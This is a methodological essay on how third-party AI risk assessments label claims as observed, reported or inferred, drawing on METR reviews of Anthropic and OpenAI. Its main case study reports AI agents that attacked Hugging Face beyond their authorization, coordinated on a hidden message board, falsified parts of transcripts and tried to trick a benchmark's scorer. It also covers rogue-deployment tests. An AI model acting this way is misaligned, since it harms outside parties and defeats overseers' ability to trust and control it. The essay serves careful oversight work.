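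METR took random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If the transcripts covered every agent, METR would find a match for every message, so the share of messages with a match is an estimate of the transcripts' coverage.

The early set had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR sampled 100 messages, leaving out files, and judged that 15 of them concerned the attack. It traced 3 of these 15 to their authors. OpenAI later searched in more detail and traced 6 of the same 15 to theirs.

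An exact binomial interval shows how far the share found in a small sample could differ from the true share by chance. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true share at which a count at least as high as the one found would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true share at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval runs from about 4% to 48% for 3 of 15, and from about 16% to 68% for 6 of 15.

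METR concluded from its count that the early set contained a minority of the attack-related activity. A count of 3 of 15 just about supports this, since the whole interval is below 50%, but a count of 6 of 15 doesn't. A larger check by OpenAI did support the conclusion. OpenAI took 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to authors in the set, which gives an interval of about 20% to 30%. METR thinks the true share was probably slightly higher because the search missed some authors.

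The messages were the same, so sampling didn't cause the change from three to six. METR's first search missed some authors, just as Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, and a binomial interval doesn't account for that kind of error. METR's count of three is an observation, but OpenAI's count of six is a reported claim unless METR checked the matches.

METR also followed the eighth step by telling OpenAI which data would let it verify completeness. After the first proposal, OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data and a clear statement of its limits, because assembling the rest would take substantial time. After a second proposal, OpenAI agreed to provide most of what METR wanted. It supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple text search for the board's address. Some overlapped with the early set, and the total came to about 1,300.

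METR then sampled another 100 messages. AI agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts for it, and they located the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases. METR believes that they found the right agent, though not the action, in 6 more. One message had no known author. METR's report doesn't use the four labels, but it has enough detail to supply them:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
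|---|---|---|
| The search returned a writing action for 93 of 100 messages | Observed | The output of METR's AI agents |
| Those 93 matches are correct | Inferred | The agents' search results, and METR's spot checks of their work in general |
| Agents in the set wrote 6 of the other 7 messages | Inferred | Agents' names, message contents and signs of lost activity |
| OpenAI copied the board on July 20 | Reported | OpenAI's statement |
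| Agents had not materially altered the board before then | Inferred | METR saw attempts to edit or delete messages, but no successes |
| Agents in the set wrote about 94.6% to nearly 100% of the messages | Inferred | An exact binomial interval for 99 of 100 |
| They were responsible for "well over 95%" of relevant activity on the board | Inferred, with a reported premise | All of the above, and the assumption that files follow the same pattern as messages |

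The published wording fits the best estimate of 99% but is slightly stronger than the sample alone can support. If the true share were exactly 95%, METR would still have traced 99 or more messages in about 4% of samples. The wording also depends on including the six likely authors. Without them, the count would be 93 of 100, with an interval of about 86% to 97%. A sample of 1,000 messages with 990 traced would have narrowed the interval to about 98.2% to 99.5% but would not have corrected any systematic errors by the AI agents.

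METR's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its breakdown of the six likely authors adds up to seven, which makes 101 messages in all. One message may fit two of the descriptions, or one count may be off by one, but both explanations are hypotheses. If the correct total were 98 of 100, the interval would start at about 93%.

METR put the share of activity that the transcripts captured lower, at "a bit over 90%". This is a different quantity, because an agent can be in the set while part of its transcript is missing. Three messages appeared between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after their likely authors' transcripts ended. One agent sent two more during a period that was wiped from its transcript when a container reset returned its working environment to an earlier state. The reset also reverted the agent's memory, and the agent later reasoned about seeing messages of its own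 that it did not remember sending.

All these messages count toward the first figure because their authors are in the set, but not toward the second, because the actions that wrote them are missing. The 93 direct matches are the main basis for "a bit over 90%", and the interval of 86% to 97% means the true share could be somewhat below 90%. METR also used a separate method to estimate that resets had erased around 3–4% of the agents' activity after they discovered the board, which is consistent with the tracing.

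The cause of some gaps is uncertain. A background script wrote the latest of the three messages, and METR thinks the end of that agent's transcript is probably missing. But METR says the agent may have finished while its script kept running, in which case the transcript is complete.

### A compact published form

Few readers want a seven-row table for every conclusion. METR (2026) used a much shorter form in its November summary on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. It states in bold that the model is "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 [another Anthropic model] on verifiable tasks". Directly below, it explains that this conclusion is based mainly on the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a test of AI research skill, along with information from Anthropic's questionnaire answers and an interview with a researcher.

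This is easy to label for anyone who knows the four statuses. METR observed the test result, Anthropic reported the rest, and METR inferred the conclusion from both. But the wording leaves out how much each part contributed. One more clause could have told readers whether METR would have reached the same conclusion from the test alone.

The summary also dates METR's observations to September 23, almost seven weeks before publication, and refers readers to a newer assessment that used much more internal information. It discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

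METR's earlier summaries made readers do more of this work. In June, METR (2026) listed its sources on Claude Mythos 5 at the top: its own tests, background knowledge of trends and earlier models, and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Several paragraphs later, it concluded "based on the available evidence" that the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR had already explained that its tests could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the conclusion must also have depended on something else, but readers can't tell how much of that came from Anthropic.

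A September summary on Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) also defines its scope in a way worth copying. METR began with the two claims it was trying to assess: that using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the model was in development. It then stated that it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to determine whether the model had particular alignment properties. Without such a statement, readers may assume that an assessor looked into these matters and found nothing wrong.

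### Words, symbols, footnotes or a table

Labeling a claim with words in the sentence itself takes the least effort, and the label stays with the sentence when somebody copies it. METR's Hugging Face report uses many of these inline labels, such as "OpenAI stated" and "we believe". They make sentences longer, and the writer has to use them consistently. "Our understanding is" is a poor choice because it could mean either that a researcher told the assessor something or that the assessor worked it out from records. It's better to keep one phrase for each status, such as "the transcript shows", "the company stated", "we infer" and "one possible explanation is".

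Symbols are shorter and suit a distinction that comes up dozens of times. METR put paraphrased reasoning in curly braces and, within them, used angle brackets for parts whose meaning it was unsure of. But readers must learn the key. METR explains its symbols in a footnote near the start, so someone who opens the report at page 60 won't know what they mean.

Footnotes keep the main text readable and have room for methods and arithmetic. They take little extra effort if the writer has already worked through the inference step, but many readers skip them. METR's counts of 3 and 6 out of 15 appear only in a footnote to an appendix, although they are the reason METR needed a larger set of transcripts.

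A claims table takes the most work. The writer has to fill in every cell, which makes a missing record or an unstated premise hard to overlook. METR used a related table in its October 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss after redactions. The writer also has to update the table when the text changes. METR sent OpenAI six versions of the Hugging Face report between August 1 and August 21, and would have had to recheck the labels each time if it had used a full claims table.

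For most assessments, the best compromise is probably to use inline words throughout, footnotes for calculations, and a table only for the five or ten claims that the main conclusion depends on. The completeness estimate would then need just three sentences in the main text:

> We infer that agents in our transcript set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board. Our AI tools traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to these agents, though for six of those we found only a likely author. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and the copy of the board.

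## Claims that rest on the developer's word or on redacted evidence

The label "reported" covers evidence of very different strength. A press release, a signed statement and an internal spreadsheet may all come from the same company, but an assessor can scrutinize some much more closely than others. Labeling is also difficult when the assessor has seen good evidence but can't show it to anyone.

### From "the company said so" to "we checked"

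In the invented incident, the company says it restored the deleted log file within an hour. An assessor could learn this in at least five ways, and the wording should distinguish between them.

| Grade | Wording | Status of the restoration claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified statement | "The company states that it restored the file within an hour." | Reported |
| Formal attestation | "In a signed answer to our question, the head of security confirmed that the company restored the file within an hour." | Reported |
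| Staff interview | "The engineer who restored the file told us it took less than an hour." | Reported |
| Document seen in private | "An internal incident record, which we read but cannot publish, gives the restoration time as 14:50." | Reported, though the assessor observed what the record contains |
| Check against raw data | "The transcript shows the deletion at 14:02, and the backup system's own log shows the restoration at 14:50." | Observed |

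Unverified statements are weak evidence, but people can still reason from them carefully. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code matched the old in quality and verbosity, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. That conclusion is an inference from a reported premise, and it depends heavily on the assumption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa also noted that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the math but no second person had.

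A formal attestation requires the company to answer a precise question on the record, so it can't easily explain a false answer as a misunderstanding. METR's closest equivalent is the checklist of assumptions it asks developers to confirm. In its October 2025 review, METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. That removed part of the benefit, because outsiders couldn't compare the answers with information that came out later.

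Interviews allow follow-up questions and can reveal disagreement that an official statement would leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found no consensus when it asked Anthropic's staff in 2026 how much of the company's speed-up came from AI. An assessment that cites an interview should make clear whether the interviewee did what they describe, saw it or heard about it from a colleague.

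An assessor who relies on a private document should state when and why the company wrote it. METR's 2025 review separates internal material that already existed from answers that Anthropic wrote for METR. The older material included the evidence used to rule that Claude Opus 4 was below a capability threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Nobody wrote that evidence to persuade METR, but the people who wrote it may have had reasons to want a particular ruling.

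The value of a check against raw data depends on how the data were selected. Anthropic also gave METR sample data from its alignment tests. An assessor can use a sample to check whether the company's summary fits it, but if the company chose the sample, its claim that the sample is typical still counts as reported. Recalculating a figure from a company's own table is an even weaker check, because it can catch only arithmetic errors.

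### METR's terms from October 2025 to November 2026

METR's published reviews are the best record of how these grades work in practice, partly because METR describes its access and constraints in unusual detail.

| Engagement | What METR saw | What it took on trust | Who could redact or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | The full report, an internal review of it, sample test data | Answers to the checklist and in interviews | Anthropic redacted its own report, and METR commented on the redactions |
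| Opus 4.6 review, February–March 2026 | The full report, plus METR's own test results | Anthropic's account of its own tests | Anthropic redacted its own report |
| Frontier Risk Report, February–March 2026 | Four companies' best internal models and nonpublic information | The companies' accounts of how they use and monitor AI | Companies could redact facts about themselves or withdraw, but not block the report |
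| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | All the facts in it | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | That the data were accurate and complete | Anthropic could redact anything nonpublic |

In the first of these, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 acting on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions side by side and found the redactions reasonable, based on their scope, the stated reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered technical matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its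 models differ across generations.

METR agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1 "based on redacted information", which included details of how that model differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public report that it had shared these details and an estimate of how much more effective compute went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. (Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms.) Readers know that the evidence exists and what it is about. The right label for METR's conclusion on Opus 4.1 is "inferred, with a redacted premise".

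Anthropic revised its report while METR was reviewing it, and METR revised its review in turn. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, so a reader who sees only the published version may think the original argument was stronger than it was.

METR handled this better with Opus 4.6. It published its reviews of both the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's report, and recommended the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. That version contained five nonpublic passages. METR also drew on evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's word, including its own time-horizon estimate and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. It noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and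 suspected there was more.

A company can also withhold evidence from readers without redacting anything. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted it to comment on. But the section relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results, so the lack of such redactions shows very little about how much readers can check. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. It did criticize the survey, which it thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

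### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the raw chain of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which nonpublic facts it could disclose. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust.

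None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a company besides the four listed took part and withdrew.

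The companies could also redact or anonymize anything nonpublic about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that this was a subjective call and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

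This disclosure is unusually candid. Labels on the published claims wouldn't reveal any of these omissions. If the report doesn't criticize a company, readers should take that as very weak evidence that METR had no criticism of it.

### The terms announced in October 2026

METR says that under the new terms in its October 2026 policy on working with AI companies, it may disclose whether a company used its right to redact and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* adds that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

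Anthropic's own announcement came a day later. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gave up any veto over what the embedded METR team publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal their contents.

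Two METR reviews that appeared after the announcement had different terms. Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their work earlier, and Anthropic could still have vetoed it. Anthropic didn't, and the changes METR made after Anthropic's feedback did not alter the conclusions. For the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. A report's date is therefore a poor guide to the assessor's freedom, so each report needs to state its own terms.

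### Labeling the November 2026 assessment

METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa writes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

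Anthropic's motives matter here, as any source's would to an intelligence analyst. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing for a stock market listing. Its chief executive had also publicly called for slower progress. A high figure might please investors but worry regulators, so it isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have wanted.

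| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's records list certain benchmark scores for unreleased models | Observed | METR read the data |
| The unreleased models earned those scores | Reported | METR did not test these models |
| Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Inferred, with a reported premise | A trend fitted to the scores |
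| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Inferred, with reported and redacted premises | The trend, plus other evidence |
| AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% | Inferred, with reported and redacted premises | METR's judgment, with substantial uncertainty |

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR could see what the records contained, but it relied on Anthropic to have run the tests properly and listed all the results. This matters most for the unreleased models, because their scores do the most to show whether progress has lastingly sped up, and outsiders can't reproduce them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary whose title refers to recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, says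 that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores make that argument much harder to sustain.

The speed-up figure of 1.9 is the rate at which scores have risen since October 2025 divided by the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. At that pace, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before. The ratio depends on whether the earlier rate was typical. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before the change and 19 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.9. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal rate was 12 points, the ratio would be about 1.6. Brinsa reports that METR's data include a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025.

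The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which is outside the interval. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Both explanations are hypotheses, since there is no evidence to show which is right.

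METR's broader conclusion of "around twice" the old rate is therefore more uncertain than the interval suggests. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. That range is a judgment, so readers should not quote it as a calculated interval. Not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

Brinsa writes that METR confidently rejected faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

 

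METR compared rival explanations and favored one, so its claim is an inference, but the 80% is a subjective estimate rather than a measurement. That figure is also a share of an uncertain quantity. If the current rate is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7. At the ends of the 95% interval, the increase is 0.5 or 1.8, so AI's part would be 0.4 or about 1.4 even if the 80% were exactly right.

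METR also saw informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR observed the votes, but the speedup itself is only reported, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. The polls also don't measure how much faster research moves overall, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

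Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just under two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The 1.97 and the 1.9 shouldn't count as independent confirmations, since Anthropic supplied the figures behind both.

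### What a redaction summary can do

METR opens the assessment with a short redaction summary that covers who could remove what and how much the removals matter. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

The summary points to a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, but METR states that the table and the notes in the text cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore check whether a conclusion rests on redacted evidence. This is much better than leaving redactions unmarked, because readers would then assume they had seen all the evidence.

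Readers can't weigh the hidden evidence themselves. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and METR considers this reliance greater than ideal. Cotra points out that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. By contrast, an accountant's opinion is easier to accept without seeing the evidence, because other accountants would apply much the same rules.

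Mowshowitz writes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell how thoroughly METR looked for one.

Anthropic has a decent reason for the redactions. If a report explained in detail how a company doubled its rate of progress, competitors could copy the methods, and the race that worries METR would speed up. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. But the same details are commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell how much of the redaction is for safety and how much is for business.

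An assessor in this position can still tell readers how much the hidden evidence matters. In the invented incident, the report might read:

> We infer that the company's monitoring would catch a second deletion. The company redacted our main evidence for this. We would not have reached a conclusion either way from the public evidence alone.

The last sentence is the most useful because it tells readers that the conclusion depends on evidence they can't see, without revealing anything confidential.

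### The UK committee's request

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted METR safety report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, writes that the letter gave the company until December 4 to provide it or explain each redaction.

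Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White gave this reason for the redactions as a whole rather than for each one. He or she accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

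The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne argued that a good reason to keep material from the public does not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

A confidential copy would let a second group, the committee, judge whether METR's conclusions follow from its evidence. The reported claims still wouldn't count as observed, because the committee would depend on Anthropic for the data. To check the data, somebody would have to rerun a sample of the benchmarks on the unreleased models or examine the original test logs.

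### Circular support

Support for a claim is circular when a developer cites an assessor's agreement as evidence, but the assessor agreed because of what the developer had said. The claim then appears to have two sources, although the developer is the only one.

Suppose a reader of the invented incident report initially gives a 50% chance that the company restored the file, and thinks the company is four times as likely to announce a restoration if it happened as if it didn't. After the company's statement, the odds of a restoration are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The assessor then writes that it agrees, and the reader counts this as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, which raises the odds to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the assessor only read the company's statement, its agreement adds no evidence, and the probability should still be 80%.

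Real cases are usually mixed. Anthropic released its 2025 pilot sabotage report with what it called an independent review by METR. METR reasoned independently, disagreed with parts of the argument, and had its own time-horizon estimates for both models. But its agreement that the low risk applied to Opus 4.1 relied on redacted information from Anthropic. If Anthropic cited that agreement as confirmation of what it had told METR about the differences between the two models, the support would be circular.

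Labels expose the circular reasoning because they make the assessor name each premise and its source. A reader can then set aside the premises that came from the developer and see what evidence is left. A reader can't do this with "We agree that the risk is low," but can with "We infer that the risk is low from our own tests and from training details that the company gave us and we did not check," where the tests are the only new evidence.

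The same test applies to the letters about the acceleration assessment. White cites METR's finding of "around twice the rate" and says that Anthropic broadly agrees with the report's conclusions. Byrne then mentions that agreement when arguing that the committee should see the full text. Anthropic's agreement carries some information, since the company knows the redacted evidence and doesn't dispute METR's reading of it. But it is not a second measurement of the speed-up, because METR's estimate came from Anthropic's scores.

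## Reconstructed evidence and how it is misread

When the original record is missing, confidential or too long to read, assessors sometimes have to use reconstructed evidence, which is rebuilt, estimated, paraphrased or summarized from other material. A fairly accurate reconstruction can still mislead people because it often looks just like an original. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face relied on estimated times, a rebuilt message database, paraphrased reasoning and AI-written summaries. METR explains how it made each of these and admits several mistakes.

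### The investigation and its data

When the agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents had set up their message board in a shared software store. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to their behavior. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether it belonged to a broader pattern.

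The roughly 1,300 transcripts included raw chains of thought. The copy of the message board had 1.2 million entries, which the investigators grouped into over 70,000 messages and files. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the research model themselves. The agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts, so even the originals were not fully reliable.

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the data came from July 7 or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and a short summary by Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, both give only July 7 to 13. Readers of either wouldn't know that the official scope included 11 earlier days about which the investigators had hardly any evidence.

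### Estimated timestamps

Each transcript listed an agent's actions in order, but the only times it gave were approximate ones for the start and end of the run. OpenAI said it didn't have enough time and computing power to recover the timestamp of every action. METR wanted to know how techniques spread from one agent to another, so it estimated the missing times.

The method starts from moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. An AI agent wrote a script to collect these known times and discard any that conflicted with the order of the transcript. METR then used linear interpolation, which spreads the steps between two known times evenly. If the known times are *t*₁ and *t*₂, and there are *n* steps from one to the other, the estimate for step *k* is:

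*t* = *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*) × (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Suppose an agent sees that it is 14:00 and, ten steps later, that it is 14:30. Spacing the steps evenly gives an estimate of 14:12 for the end of the fourth step, but steps are rarely equally long. If the first step took 21 minutes and the others took one minute each, the fourth step ended at 14:24.

Interpolation doesn't work before the first known time or after the last. METR estimated times in those periods by extending the trend if at least four known times nearby fitted a straight line well, and otherwise used the approximate start or end of the run. It also adjusted for container resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

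To test the method, METR hid one known time, estimated it from the others and compared the estimate with the known time. It did this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. Roughly 280 estimates were off by more than five minutes. The fifth-worst was off by about 20 minutes and the worst by about nine hours.

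The test favored easy cases, as METR acknowledges. It included only known times with others on both sides, and known times tend to come in clusters. Suppose an agent sees the clock at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02, and then not until 13:00. If METR hides 10:01, the estimate can't be off by more than a minute. An estimate for an action between 10:02 and 13:00 could be off by almost three hours, but METR has no known time in that gap to test it against. The 99.8% figure therefore mostly reflects cases where other known times were close by, and the figure for all actions is unknown.

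METR also asked OpenAI to look up the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were known times, which proved accurate to within a few seconds, and ten were interpolated, which proved accurate to within a few minutes. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on METR's own data, but ten interpolated times is a small sample. If three in ten interpolated times were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 3% of the time. All ten also fell between known times, so the check didn't cover the beginnings and ends of transcripts.

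These errors matter most for claims about who acted first. If one agent's estimated time is 16:02 and another's is 16:06, and each could be off by five minutes, the second agent may have acted first. Estimates with that margin settle the order only if they are more than ten minutes apart. Where few times are known, the margin can be wider, and even an hour's gap may not settle the order.

METR ran into this problem itself. At least three agents seemed to have developed a technique before the agent whose version became popular, and METR gives inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation. Another event seemed to have happened before the message board existed. METR thinks this is wrong, and that either the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or its AI classifier had misidentified the event.

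An assessor can often establish the order of two events without estimating any times. If one agent's transcript shows it reading another agent's message, the message came first. The board also recorded when agents posted. Late in the incident, some agents published keys that let others verify their messages, and METR lists two of these keys as appearing 1.2 seconds apart. Estimated times could not have shown which key came first.

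### The rebuilt message database

Even the original copy of the message board needed some reconstruction before anyone could count messages. Agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, and over a million entries were pieces of 5,855 files. METR identified these pieces and sorted the remaining messages mostly by searching for typical text patterns.

The resulting numbers are easy to misread. METR reports about 63,000 messages, excluding files, but its categories for July 7 to 13 add up to 70,288. The lower figure almost certainly leaves out the 6,925 messages METR classed as automated logs or coordination, since subtracting them from 70,288 gives 63,363, METR's exact count of "semantic messages" for that period. Adding the period's 5,161 files to the 70,288 messages gives 75,449, so "over 70,000 messages and files" is still correct.

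Another table lists 351 messages from scripts that agents left behind to find out how the benchmark scored them. In an appendix more than 40 pages later, METR says that most of these are probably false positives, so anyone who cites the table alone will probably overstate the number of such messages.

METR built a second, richer database because many messages made no sense without their context. GPT-5.6 Sol went through each transcript one context window at a time (the amount of text a model can process at once). In each window, it picked out the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important the agent read, and briefly summarized what they meant. Software then matched the messages that agents wrote with those that other agents read. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the results by project, such as attacking Hugging Face or tricking the scorer.

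This database has about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, roughly 35,000 more than the board's total, even though it was supposed to include only the important ones. METR thinks it counted perhaps 2–10% of messages twice because of failed matches, which could explain at most about 11,000 of the extra messages. It expects that more of them are messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for example because they were too long.

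So charts drawn from this database include some messages that agents tried to post but didn't. METR considers the database reasonably representative, which would make the share of messages about each project more reliable than the totals. But the shares could also be wrong if posts about some projects failed more often than posts about others. Suppose agents post 60 messages about an attack and 40 about other things, and the database also includes 30 failed posts about the attack and 4 about other things. The attack's share would then be 67% in the database, compared with 60% of the messages actually posted.

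METR built the database from the transcripts, so the database also can't show what is missing from them. METR therefore started its completeness estimate from the board instead.

In some charts, METR also weighted each message by the square of its importance score, so a message that scores 5 counts 25 times as much as one that scores 1. This is a sensible way to show which messages changed what agents did, but it doesn't show how many messages agents sent. Filtering by importance has a similar effect. At about 16:00 on July 11, a majority of the messages on the board concerned Hugging Face, but among those rated highly important, around 90% did. Both figures can be right, and a report that gives only one should say which it is.

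GPT-5.6 Terra often confused two of the project categories, so METR merged them to avoid false precision. Readers lost a distinction, but two unreliable lines on the chart would have served them worse.

### Paraphrased reasoning

METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others. Its notation lets readers tell them apart:

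| Notation | What it means | Example from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | Raw text | "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." |
| Curly braces | METR's paraphrase | `{I have no permissions. I'll post to the message board}` |
| Angle brackets inside curly braces | METR wasn't sure what this part of the original meant | `{I'll tell the board that I <solved this problem>, this will help my peers}` |

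METR also prints some raw passages in separate blocks without quotation marks, so the curly braces are a more dependable sign than quotation marks. Bold type within a raw passage is METR's emphasis. Square brackets sometimes mark a redaction and sometimes contain a description, such as "[Excitement]".

People can misread a paraphrase even if they know it is one. The raw passages are choppy and often leave out the subject, as in "Need decide". The paraphrases are mostly complete sentences, which makes the agents seem calmer and more deliberate. The raw passages also use "we", while the paraphrases mostly use "I". The paraphrased agents may have actually written "I", or METR may have changed it for readability. Someone studying whether agents thought of themselves as individuals or as a group shouldn't use the paraphrases as evidence.

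METR seems to have paraphrased one passage twice. In both versions, an agent reasons that providing some evidence would be altruistic, even though it won't see that evidence after it exits. One version mentions a `<periodic check>` and the other an `<automated check>`. METR rightly uses angle brackets to mark this detail as uncertain, but doesn't mention that the two versions probably have the same source, so a reader could easily count them as two agents.

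Text in quotation marks isn't always an unbroken copy of the original either. METR's AI analysis had split one inter-agent message into two parts, and METR joined them after it had left OpenAI's offices. According to a footnote, the result makes sense in context but may not be fully accurate. Many raw passages also contain ellipses, and readers can't tell how much text was left out.

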